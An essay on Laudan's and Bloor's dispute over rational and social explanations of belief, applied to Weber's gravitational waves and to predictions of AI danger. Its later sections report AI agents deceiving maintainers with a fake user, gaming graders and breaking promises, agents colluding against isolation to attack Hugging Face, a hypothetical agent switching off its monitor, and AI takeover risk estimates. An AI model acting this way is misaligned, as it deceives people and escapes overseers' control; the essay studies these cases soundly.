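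Bloor similarly argued in 1982 that scientists sometimes change their theories without new evidence and sometimes keep them despite new evidence. He concluded that the stability of a system of belief is "the prerogative of its users".

The physicist N. David Mermin objected in 1998 that scientists rarely have a wealth of theories that fit the data, and struggle to find even one. Lõhkivi reports that Bloor replied that the strong programme had been saying the same thing. If no theory fits perfectly, something has to explain why scientists prefer one imperfect theory to another, and he thinks their shared solutions to this problem are conventions. The reply is fair, but if scientists have only a few workable theories, convention can settle only the choice among them.

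### Laudan's first objection: logic is not all of rationality

Laudan replied to Hesse and Bloor in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990). He accepts that for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories logically imply it. But scientists also follow rules of good reasoning that go beyond deductive logic. For example, they prefer theories that have made surprising predictions correctly or passed tests on many kinds of phenomena. Two theories can imply the same observations even though one has much better support by these rules.

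Laudan then distinguishes two claims about how much the evidence leaves open:

- Nonuniqueness: for any theory, there is at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- The egalitarian thesis: the evidence supports every theory as well as any of its rivals.

The grocery bill fits nonuniqueness but not the egalitarian thesis, since it does not distinguish one orange from two but does rule out six. Laudan thinks nonuniqueness may be true, but he argues that nobody has established the egalitarian thesis, which would make a flat earth as well supported as a round one. Yet he thinks Bloor needs the egalitarian thesis, because if evidence can count decisively against a belief, its stability is not simply up to the people who use it. Laudan acknowledges that Bloor elsewhere denied that just any supposed law would work in any circumstances.

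He also finds a mistake in Bloor's reasoning. New evidence is neither always necessary nor always sufficient to change scientists' minds, but it does not follow that evidence never compels reasonable scientists to change them. Surgery is not always necessary or sufficient to cure gallstones, but it is sometimes the right treatment.

As Quine argued, people can always save a theory from a failed prediction by dropping another assumption, but they usually also lose the ability to explain other things that assumption helped explain. An astronomer who refused to assume anything about the number of planets could have kept Newton's law, but could no longer have used it to predict any planet's path. Assuming an eighth planet was better, because astronomers could look for it.

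Laudan's main historical example is the shape of the earth. Newton's theory implied that the earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator, while the version of Descartes's theory current in the 1730s implied that it is longer from pole to pole. The Paris academy of sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to take measurements. The scientists who assembled the results generally sympathised with the Cartesians, but they agreed with everyone else that the earth bulges at the equator. Scientists took this as decisive evidence for Newton's theory over Descartes's.

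According to Laudan, the scientists were following a rule: when two theories make conflicting predictions and a test presupposes neither, accept the one that predicts correctly. The rule and the measurements together settled the choice. The scientists' sympathies are also a poor explanation of their conclusion, since they favoured the theory that lost.

But Laudan's verdict holds only for people who accept the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he cannot take such rules for granted in a reply to Quine, who held that people can revise their rules of reasoning along with their other beliefs. A sociologist can then ask why the scientists of the 1730s accepted this rule. The answer need not be social, however. Quine thought that people are psychologically inclined to change as few of their beliefs as possible.

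Okasha (2000), in *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"*, argues that Laudan fails to refute the sociologists, but that their argument still fails because nobody has shown that the version of underdetermination it requires is true. *Underdetermination and the explanation of theory-acceptance*, a response to Okasha, argues that this criticism is too weak and also questions the step from underdetermination to a sociological explanation.

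### Laudan's second objection: support is not cause

Laudan's second objection is to that step. Underdetermination is a thesis about which theories the evidence supports, and he argues that it implies nothing about what causes scientists to believe them.

Suppose Tom finds the bill for $10 and wants to know how many oranges his sister bought. He tries two, sees that six apples would bring the total to $10, and looks no further. The bill supports three other answers equally well, but Tom believes she bought two oranges because he happened to try that number first.

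This objection also creates a difficulty for Laudan. If evidence that favours neither theory does not show what caused a belief, evidence that favours one of them does not show it either. The measurements from Lapland and Peru strongly favoured Newton's theory, but someone in Paris could have accepted it to please a patron, without looking at the figures. The arationality assumption rules out a sociological explanation of a belief only if the belief's rational merits explain why someone holds it. By Laudan's argument, a historian cannot conclude that someone accepted a theory for its merits just because it had the best support.

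Laudan's best answer is that a theory's merits explain a belief through the believer's grasp of them. If an astronomer changes his mind because he reads the measurements and sees that they contradict Descartes, his new belief has a rational cause. Laudan leaves room for this in a footnote, where he allows that it is sometimes reasonable to speak of reasons as causes. He warns only against inferring causes directly from the logical relations between statements.

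This answer saves the assumption, but the historian then needs evidence, of the kind Newton-Smith asked for, that the astronomer saw that Newton's theory was better and changed his mind for that reason.

The same answer gives Hesse a better argument. If grasping reasons causes beliefs, then a scientist who sees that the evidence favours neither of two theories, and accepts one anyway, must have some further cause for preferring it. Underdetermination is then evidence of a further cause, but only when the scientist has considered both theories, and Tom never considered three oranges. To conclude that the further cause is social, Hesse also needs her claim that it is neither individual psychology nor historical accident.

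Laudan can accept this improved argument, because his rule already lets sociologists explain choices between equally good theories. He and Hesse would then disagree mainly about how often the evidence leaves scientists with such a choice.

### Fuller's warning

The philosopher Steve Fuller thought this agreement should worry sociologists. In a 1990 commentary that Lõhkivi discusses, he warned that their use of underdetermination tends to bring back the arationality assumption. If incomplete evidence is what justifies looking for social causes, sociologists have no reason to look for them where the evidence is complete. A foolproof method for choosing theories would then leave the sociology of scientific knowledge with nothing to explain.

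Sociologists who argue this way tacitly accept Laudan's rule and dispute only how many beliefs it leaves for them to explain. They also give up the symmetry principle, because they explain a choice by reasons when the evidence settles it and by social causes when it does not. Fuller advised them not to rely on the argument. He regarded Quine as Laudan's ally and thought their views differed only in minor ways.

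Lõhkivi thinks the danger arises only for sociologists who treat the social as whatever reasons leave unexplained. Sociologists who think, as Bloor does, that standards of reasoning are themselves social can accept underdetermination without this danger. But they hardly need it, because they could help explain even a choice that the evidence had settled completely.

In 1983 the sociologists Karin Knorr Cetina and Michael Mulkay made the more modest claim that underdetermination makes it more likely that some non-logical factor shapes scientists' choices. They conceded that it does not prove that social factors do. Laudan could agree, since his rules of good reasoning also go beyond logic. Only studies of particular cases could show how much of the non-logical influence is social.

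Sociological studies of science face the same problem of underdetermination as the sciences they examine, since their evidence can fit more than one explanation. The letters and minutes a historian uses may fit an explanation by career interests and one by friendship equally well. *Rationality Theory and the Strong Programme in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, a critique of Bloor's approach, argues that underdetermination weakens sociological explanations at least as much as rational ones.

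### Weber's gravitational waves

The dispute between Collins and Franklin over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves illustrates these arguments. According to Einstein's theory, moving bodies produce these waves, which are extremely weak. Weber tried to detect them with two large aluminium bars placed far apart. A wave should disturb both bars at the same time, so he looked for simultaneous signals. He reported a rate about 1,000 times higher than physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other experiments found nothing, and by 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim.

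Collins argued that these failures could not settle the matter, because of what he calls the experimenter's regress. As Perovic (2017) summarises it in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, physicists judge an instrument good because it produces good results, and judge the results good because a good instrument produced them. Nobody could tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and nobody could find that out without a working detector. So a physicist who found no waves might have shown that there were none, or might have run the experiment badly.

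Collins interviewed physicists to find out how they reached agreement anyway. According to Iseda, the considerations Collins found included an experimenter's honesty, skill, personality and nationality, the laboratory's reputation, and whether the scientist worked in industry or at a university. Collins (1981) adds in *Son of Seven Sexes* that the physicist Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unambiguous rejection, which seemed to prompt others to do the same. Collins considered the results themselves "essentially ambivalent".

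Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that calibration need not have ended the regress. Weber's critics put artificial pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that they could find them. Neither they nor Weber could find the pulses by Weber's method. Collins replies that Weber could have held out longer by denying that artificial pulses behave like gravitational waves. He would then have kept his claim and blamed another assumption, which is the kind of rescue Quine described.

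In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Franklin (2010) explains why he thinks the evidence was clear enough. The critics had exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's work. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

Weber had suggested that a gravitational wave might release energy stored in the bar. This would make his detector more sensitive than others believed, which might have saved his claim. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by sending pulses too faint to detect into their own bar for two months. None of the pulses became detectable.

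Franklin concedes that physicists had no formal rule for deciding between Weber and his critics, but denies that this made their decision unreasonable. His reply applies Laudan's first objection, that reasoning can be good without being deductive.

Collins is right that the number of failed experiments does not remove the doubt about calibration, because all the critics had to assume that artificial pulses were a fair substitute for waves. But rejecting this assumption would not have explained away the programming error or the four-hour gap. Weber's defenders would have needed a separate answer to each, so the evidence did not support the two sides equally. Franklin also points out in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravity-wave experiment is not typical of physics experiments. Even if its results had been ambiguous, they would be weak evidence that experimental results usually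 are.

But Laudan's second objection applies to Franklin. A list of good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim does not show that those reasons persuaded the physicists. Some may have studied the program, and others may have followed Garwin. Collins's interviews are more direct evidence about causes, though people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. The interviews also partly support Franklin, since many of the physicists mentioned the failed calibration of Weber's detector.

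Some of the considerations Collins calls non-scientific may be good reasons too. A physicist who cannot repeat an experiment has to judge the experimenter's honesty and competence, and Franklin himself says a claim's plausibility depends partly on the credibility of whoever makes it. An experimenter's nationality is much harder to defend as a reason. If a physicist rejected Weber's results because of his nationality, a sociologist could explain that rejection under Laudan's rule, even though there was good evidence against the results.

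In his 1994 reply to Franklin, Collins agreed that the scientific reasons had been important, but said that they were not enough to reach a conclusion and that most of the other reasons were reasonable in some sense. He also claimed that reasonableness is itself a social category. This avoids the problem Fuller described, because a sociologist can then give a social explanation even where the scientific reasons are sufficient. But it also makes the experimenter's regress unnecessary as an argument for sociology, since even a choice settled by the evidence would be social in this sense. And a standard of reasonableness that all the physicists shared cannot explain why Weber defended his results until his death in 2000 while nearly everyone else rejected them.

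### McMullin's middle position

McMullin's *The Rational and the Social* (1981) draws distinctions that suit this mixed case. It separates epistemic factors, broadly those that bear on whether a claim deserves belief, from non-epistemic ones, and divides the epistemic factors into standard and non-standard. In the dispute over Weber, the failed replications would presumably be a standard epistemic factor and an experimenter's nationality a non-epistemic one. Trust in an experimenter's honesty is harder to place, because it bears on whether to believe a result but also depends on social relations. McMullin presumes neither that reasons explain a belief nor that social causes do, so a historian who follows him has to find out which of these factors made a difference to each physicist's judgment.

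## How Laudan's rule would sort predictions of AI danger

Laudan wrote about scientific theories and did not discuss AI danger. But his rule is about beliefs in general, so it also covers the belief that AI will, or will not, cause a particular harm by a particular date. A historian who wants to explain such a prediction has the same task as one who studies Weber's critics. Applied to predictions, Laudan's rule gives the historian five steps:

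1. Fix the claim, the person and the date.
2. Recover the evidence and arguments that the person could have had on that date.
3. Judge, by a standard stated in advance, whether they made the belief rational.
4. If they did, find out whether they led the person to the belief.
5. Leave to sociologists only the beliefs that fail step 3 or step 4.

The date of a prediction matters because people change their minds. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. He held the two views on different evidence, so a historian has to judge them separately.

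It can also be hard to tell what someone believed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the forecasting website Metaculus gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Forecasters who are unsure about a rare disaster therefore do best to enter a number near the top of the range they find plausible. A historian who took that number for the forecaster's belief would be explaining a belief the forecaster didn't hold.

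Under step 2, discoveries made after a prediction don't count. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Christiano's reasons for his new view was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results could support a forecast made in November 2026, but not one made in 2024. Two people can also have different evidence on the same day, since employees of an AI company see test results that outsiders do not.

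Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it matters at step 3. Someone may spend a career studying how AI could escape human control while thinking such an escape unlikely. That person is pursuing the idea without accepting it, so the historian should not count the career as a prediction.

### Four forecasters

Suppose a bank uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In January, someone asks four people whether any of the agents will switch off the software that monitors it before the end of the year.

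- Nadia has read about tests in which similar agents usually switched off their monitors. She says yes.
- Oscar works at the bank. Its records show that the agents have completed thousands of tasks without trying this, and engineers have blocked the commands they would need. He says no.
- Petra has looked at no evidence. All her friends expect AI to run out of control, and she would feel out of place if she disagreed. She says yes.
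- Simon has looked at no evidence either. His company sells such agents, and he does not like to think that they could be dangerous. He says no.

In October an agent finds a way around the block and switches off the software. Nadia and Petra were right, and Oscar and Simon were wrong.

| | Forecaster | Explanation if we sort by outcome | Explanation under Laudan's rule | What Bloor would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
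| Reasoned and correct | Nadia | Evidence | Evidence | Who taught her that tests are a good guide to what happens in a bank? |
| Reasoned and mistaken | Oscar | Social causes | Evidence | Who taught him that past records are a good guide to what agents will do? |
| Unreasoned and correct | Petra | Evidence | Sociologists may look for social causes | How did her friends come to expect disaster, and what does dissent cost in their circle? |
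| Unreasoned and mistaken | Simon | Social causes | Sociologists may look for social causes | How did his colleagues come to think the agents safe, and what does doubt cost in his company? |

People often explain a disagreement by saying that those who were right saw the evidence and those who were wrong had social motives. Boudry and Pigliucci, in *Vindicating Science — By Bringing It Down*, describe the habit behind this. People rarely wonder why someone believes that the earth orbits the sun, but they look for bad company or gullibility when someone believes that Elvis is still alive. Boudry and Pigliucci think Laudan's rule rests on the same false opposition between the rational and the social.

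Laudan's rule and the habit of sorting by outcome share that opposition, but while they sort Nadia and Simon the same way, they sort Oscar and Petra differently. Sorting by outcome explains Petra's prediction by evidence she never looked at, and Oscar's by a social motive, although he reasoned well from the bank's records.

Sorting by outcome can still seem to work, because people who reason well are usually right more often. Suppose that 50 of 100 forecasters reason well and 35 of them are right, while the other 50 do not reason at all and 25 of them are right. A historian who sorted all 100 by outcome would give the wrong type of explanation for 40 of them, namely the 25 who were right without reasoning and the 15 who reasoned well but were wrong.

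Bloor would ask the same kinds of question about all four forecasters. Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, quotes his objection to letting explanation "hinge on prior evaluations", because the causes that historians find will then follow their own judgments. This objection is strong against sorting by outcome, and it has some force against Laudan too, because step 3 is also an evaluation. If historians don't look for social causes in Nadia's case once her reasoning has passed the test, they will miss any that exist. For instance, the laboratory whose tests she read may have published only its most alarming results because its funders wanted them. Laudan could reply that this would be a fact about her evidence and not about how she reasoned from it, but a historian would still need it to explain why she said yes.

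Narayanan and Kapoor's essay follows Laudan's order, though they do not mention him. They first argue that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction have no good basis. There are no past cases to count, as there are for car accidents, and no reliable theory to calculate from, as there is for asteroid impacts. They then suggest social causes for the estimates. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause of AI safety.

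Narayanan and Kapoor offer these causes as reasons why estimates may be too high. Bloor would also ask what leads people to give low estimates, such as working for a company that would lose money if governments restricted its products. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that someone who believes AI is terrifyingly powerful is perfectly rational to expect a serious chance of harm. If they are right about how people enter the field, researchers reason well from a premise that is common among them partly for social reasons. Laudan's rule has no obvious place for the researchers' expectation of harm, since its rational and social explanations fit together.

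Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy, and discloses a job at Metaculus. Laudan would have us examine the reply before considering the job. Bloor would ask about the professional interests on both sides, whatever he thought of the arguments.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

The four people at the bank answered yes or no, but forecasters often give probabilities. If someone says there is a 20 per cent chance of an incident and one occurs, the forecast was neither correct nor mistaken, so it does not fit in the table. To judge such forecasts, we need a measure of how close they came to what happened.

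The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all events, and a lower score is better. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

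Suppose Vera and Hugo estimate the chance that each of ten companies will have a certain kind of AI accident within a year. Vera finds that about one in five similar companies had such an accident last year, so she says 20 per cent for each. Hugo, without doing any research, says 90 per cent for each because alarming forecasts get him invited to speak at conferences. The first company has an accident, and by the end of the year two of the ten have had one.

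| | Score when an accident happens | Score when none happens | Average over ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hugo (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Over all ten companies, Hugo does far worse than the other forecaster, and worse than if he had said 50 per cent every time. But anyone who heard only about the first company would think Hugo was the much better forecaster.

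In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. He wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". In his example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on his scale of 0 to 2, which is 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so saying 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The forecaster got a lower, better score by telling wet occasions from dry ones. Vera gave all her companies the same number, so her forecasts did not distinguish between them.

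Real forecasters' scores usually differ much less than Vera's and Hugo's, which are 0.63 apart for the first company. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published average scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting, and 0.121 for the general public. That gap is 0.025, and it takes many events to show such a small gap reliably.

Rare events make this harder. Suppose a third forecaster, Leo, says 0 per cent for every company out of laziness. He scores 0.20, not much worse than Vera. If a share *p* of the events happen, someone who always says *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) and someone who always says zero scores *p*, so the careful forecaster is ahead by only *p*². That is 0.04 when one company in five has an accident, and 0.0001 when one in a hundred does.

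The score is just as bad at detecting people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of ranking the accurate forecaster higher.

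### What one outcome can show

The accident at the first company is some evidence for Hugo's number. He gave it a 90 per cent chance and Vera gave it 20 per cent, so it was 4.5 times as likely if he was right as if she was. But it is evidence only about the risk at that company. Whether Hugo's belief was rational depends on what he knew beforehand, and he knew nothing about the company. The accident also can't show why he said 90 per cent, since he would have said it whether or not the accident happened.

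A long record provides more evidence, but mainly about the forecaster's method. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues, calibration is a property of a forecaster's general method, not of any single estimate. A forecaster with an excellent record may still answer one question carelessly.

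A good record does not settle step 4 either. If Hugo started copying Vera's numbers, he would get the same score as her without having studied any company. He might copy her because he knew about her record, which would be a good reason, or because he wanted to impress her. The historian would have to find out his reason.

### The choice of standard

Step 3 requires a standard, and different standards can sort the same belief differently. Laudan's own standard would be problem-solving effectiveness. Two other candidates are calibration, which favours the estimates of people with good track records, and expert consensus, which favours the estimates of people who know the subject.

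Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Suppose an engineer read these results in 2023 and adopted the experts' figure. The engineer's belief is rational by the standard of expert consensus, so sociologists have nothing to explain. The figure is about eight times too high by the standard of calibration, so sociologists may ask why the engineer listened to the experts. The standard of problem-solving effectiveness doesn't clearly settle whether the belief is rational, because it ranks theories and research traditions without turning the ranking into a percentage.

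None of the three standards is clearly best for this purpose:

- Calibration is the easiest to measure, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved soon. According to Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, nobody knows whether that skill carries over to distant events. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it.
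- Expert consensus makes use of detailed knowledge, but someone has to decide who the experts are. It also suits Bloor better than Laudan. Shahryari reports that for Bloor no authority higher than the consensus of scientists decides what counts as evidence. If following the consensus is what makes a belief rational, the belief has a social cause because it is rational.
- Problem-solving effectiveness may show which account of AI it was reasonable to accept without showing whether the risk of disaster was 1 per cent or 10.

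Laudan could count a theory's successful predictions as solved problems, which would bring his standard closer to calibration, but weighting the problems would still be difficult. A historian who uses his rule should therefore choose a standard before looking at the results, and check whether another standard would change them. Otherwise the historian could easily pick the standard that makes their own side look rational.

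### Christiano's warning and other unresolved predictions

Many predictions of AI danger have neither come true nor failed yet. On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on earth, as humans do now, and that a person would have no more chance of stopping them than of stopping the US military.

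Christiano said it was hard to say what "high" meant, but put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped it was lower, because governments might slow development. A week later, in an interview that Constantin describes, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

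Nobody can sort this warning by its outcome before November 2029, and perhaps not even then. The 50 per cent chance of a takeover applies only if development continues at full speed. If governments slow development and no takeover follows, that part of the forecast remains untested. If they slow it because of the warning, the warning's success will have prevented anyone from checking it. Even if development continues at full speed, a 50 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not a takeover happens.

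The one-year figure is hardly easier to check. If there is no takeover by November 2027, someone who said 10 per cent scores 0.01 and someone who said 1 per cent scores 0.0001. That outcome is 99 per cent likely on the lower estimate and 90 per cent on the higher, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. A takeover would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, but historians might not survive to record it.

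In the meantime, people can sort the warning by the outcome they expect. Those who expect a takeover may say that Christiano understands the evidence, and those who don't may attribute his warning to a career spent worrying about AI. Laudan's rule doesn't depend on the outcome, so a historian can apply it now.

Christiano cited other evidence besides the mathematical results. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. His example was a safety test in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the people in charge of the software obstructed it, the agent created a fake user to persuade them that the code was acceptable.

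This is good evidence that AI agents can deceive people to complete a task. To conclude from it that AI will take over within three years, one also has to assume that AI will soon be much more capable and that people will not be able to control it. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) estimates a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A historian would have to judge how well the evidence of November 2026 supported that estimate, and the answer might depend on the standard of evidence used.

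His career does not explain well why he changed his mind. Before he joined the board, he had led safety work at OpenAI and at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so he had spent years on the subject while holding his milder view. The evidence he cited was new, so it better explains the timing. He joined the board at about the time of his first warning, but he said he was joining to reduce the danger, which would make the appointment a result of his new belief, not its cause. Bloor would still ask why he found the evidence so alarming, and his training may help explain that.

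Under Laudan's rule, the warning and the numbers may also need different kinds of explanation. The evidence might make it rational to believe that the risk had become serious without showing whether it was 5, 10 or 20 per cent. If so, the merits of the belief would explain why Christiano gave a warning but not why he chose 10 per cent, and a sociologist could ask where that figure came from. The same would apply to a sceptic who agreed there was some risk and put it at 0.1 per cent.

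## Four predictions of AI danger examined under the rule

Nobody can check Christiano's forecast yet, but we can check some older predictions against what has happened since. Four of them, made between 1965 and 2019, each combine several claims. One claim is about how AI will behave or how people will use it, and others may be about when this will happen or how much harm it will do. Someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when, and can have good reasons for one claim but poor reasons for another. A historian who uses Laudan's rule therefore has to classify each claim separately.

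### Systems that game their objectives

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by following the letter of its objective without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. They expected such behaviour to "become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They did not say how soon this would happen, how common it would become or how much harm it would do.

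They had examples to support this. An automated design process that should have produced a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing agents were already winning by exploiting glitches. They also gave six general causes:

- The system may see only part of the situation, like the robot with its eyes closed.
- A complicated system has more places where a flaw could affect the reward.
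- The reward may depend on an abstract idea that a program has learned to recognise only imperfectly.
- A measure that normally accompanies success may stop doing so once a system tries to maximise it. A robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.
- The objective may reinforce itself. An advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still.
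- Some physical device has to calculate the reward, and a capable agent could tamper with it.

Several of these causes get worse as systems become more complex, so the prediction was a reasonable one in 2016.

Later research supports it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that models cheated on its tests even though they were aware that users would not want this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they expect to be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their work.

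Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required choosing between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

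The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so what the model had learned about the grader affected the late version much more than the early one. The same experiment on people would show historians whether a reason caused a belief, but nobody can copy a forecaster and change what one copy has read.

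The experiment measures reward-seeking, which is not quite the same as reward hacking. A model can exploit a flaw without having any idea of a grader, and a model that tries to please its grader may behave well if the grader is a good one. Still, the two seem to be connected. In tests of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. But the o3 results support the mechanism better than the claim about complexity, because they compare stages of one training run, not simpler and more complex environments. The trend also varied between tests.

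The 2016 paper also suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating agent, and warned that a capable agent might recognise them. Højmark and colleagues give selected examples of similar behaviour, including a model that concluded it should follow users' preferences because the graders would reward that.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they could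 pass only by deceiving the scorer.

The agents were trying to score well without doing what the designers wanted, as the 2016 paper had predicted. The paper did not predict that hundreds of agents would do it together. It is harder to tell whether the behaviour has become more common. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But people now use far more agents, so the number of incidents would have grown even if each agent cheated no more often than before.

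As far as the mechanism is concerned, the prediction belongs in the same cell as Nadia's, reasoned and correct. Laudan would explain it by the examples and arguments in the paper, provided these led its writers to the belief. Six people, including Christiano, wrote the paper, and they may not all have reached the belief in the same way.

Bloor would ask why they chose these dangers. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wanted problems that researchers could already experiment on. They also thought that discussions of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative. Their training in machine learning may have taught them to prefer problems they could test. That would help explain which dangers they wrote about, but it wouldn't weaken their arguments.

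### An ultraintelligent machine by 2000

Unlike Amodei and colleagues, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a date. In a passage that the website organism.earth quotes, he called it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, and argued as follows:

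1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than people are.
3. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

This was only partly a prediction of danger. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

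Good's date was wrong, since nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but none far surpasses the best people at every intellectual activity. The explosion remains untested in the form he described, because it starts with a machine that does not yet exist.

The argument for an explosion contains no date, so Good also had to estimate how soon people could build the first machine. He thought its designers would have to understand the brain or human thought better, and he offered a theory of the brain to help them. The theory modified an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb, which Good called speculative, that groups of brain cells work together as units. Good also noted that computers could be about a million times faster than the brain. These were reasons to take the project seriously,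 but it is less clear that they justified better than even odds of a machine within 36 years.

The failure of the prediction does not settle that question. "More probable than not" means more than 50 per cent, so Good's Brier score was above 0.25. But events correctly given a 51 per cent chance still fail to happen almost half the time. A historian has to judge the estimate by the evidence Good had when he wrote it. He wrote it earlier than the publication date suggests, finishing a first draft in April 1963 and amending it slightly in May 1964.

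Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", partly because of his theory of the brain. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, so he may turn out to have been right about the design even if that theory is wrong.

Under Laudan's rule, the explosion argument can explain why Good believed in an explosion. If the evidence of 1964 also made his date reasonable, he is like Oscar, who reasoned well and was wrong, and sociologists have nothing to explain. If it did not, they may ask where the date came from, perhaps starting with his colleagues. Good had broken codes during the war alongside Alan Turing, who also expected great things of machines, and he thanks a typist at IDA, an American defence research institute. Bloor would ask about these connections in either case, to explain the neural circuitry as well as the date.

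### The decision to withhold GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It released a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it was concerned that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

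OpenAI had said that people could misuse the model, not that they would, so this was not a failed prediction. Withholding the model could be rational even if misuse was unlikely. Suppose OpenAI saw a 5 per cent chance of misuse that would do 100 units of harm, and waiting would prevent that harm but do 2 units of harm itself. Waiting would then reduce harm by 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3 units on average. Even if waiting was the right decision, OpenAI would expect to find no misuse 95 per cent of the time.

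The November finding was also weak evidence about the full model, because OpenAI had not yet released it and the finding mostly concerned the smaller versions. If the delay prevented some misuse, it helped produce the outcome that made it look unnecessary. Misuse of generated text can also be hard to detect, because a competent forger does not disclose that the text was generated.

OpenAI had better support for the mechanism. Researchers working with the company adapted GPT-2 to write in support of several extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. They did not show that extremists were doing this, or that readers would be harmed if they did. OpenAI's claim about what the model could do was therefore reasoned and correct. Its concern about the scale of harm was also reasoned, but too vague to count as correct or mistaken.

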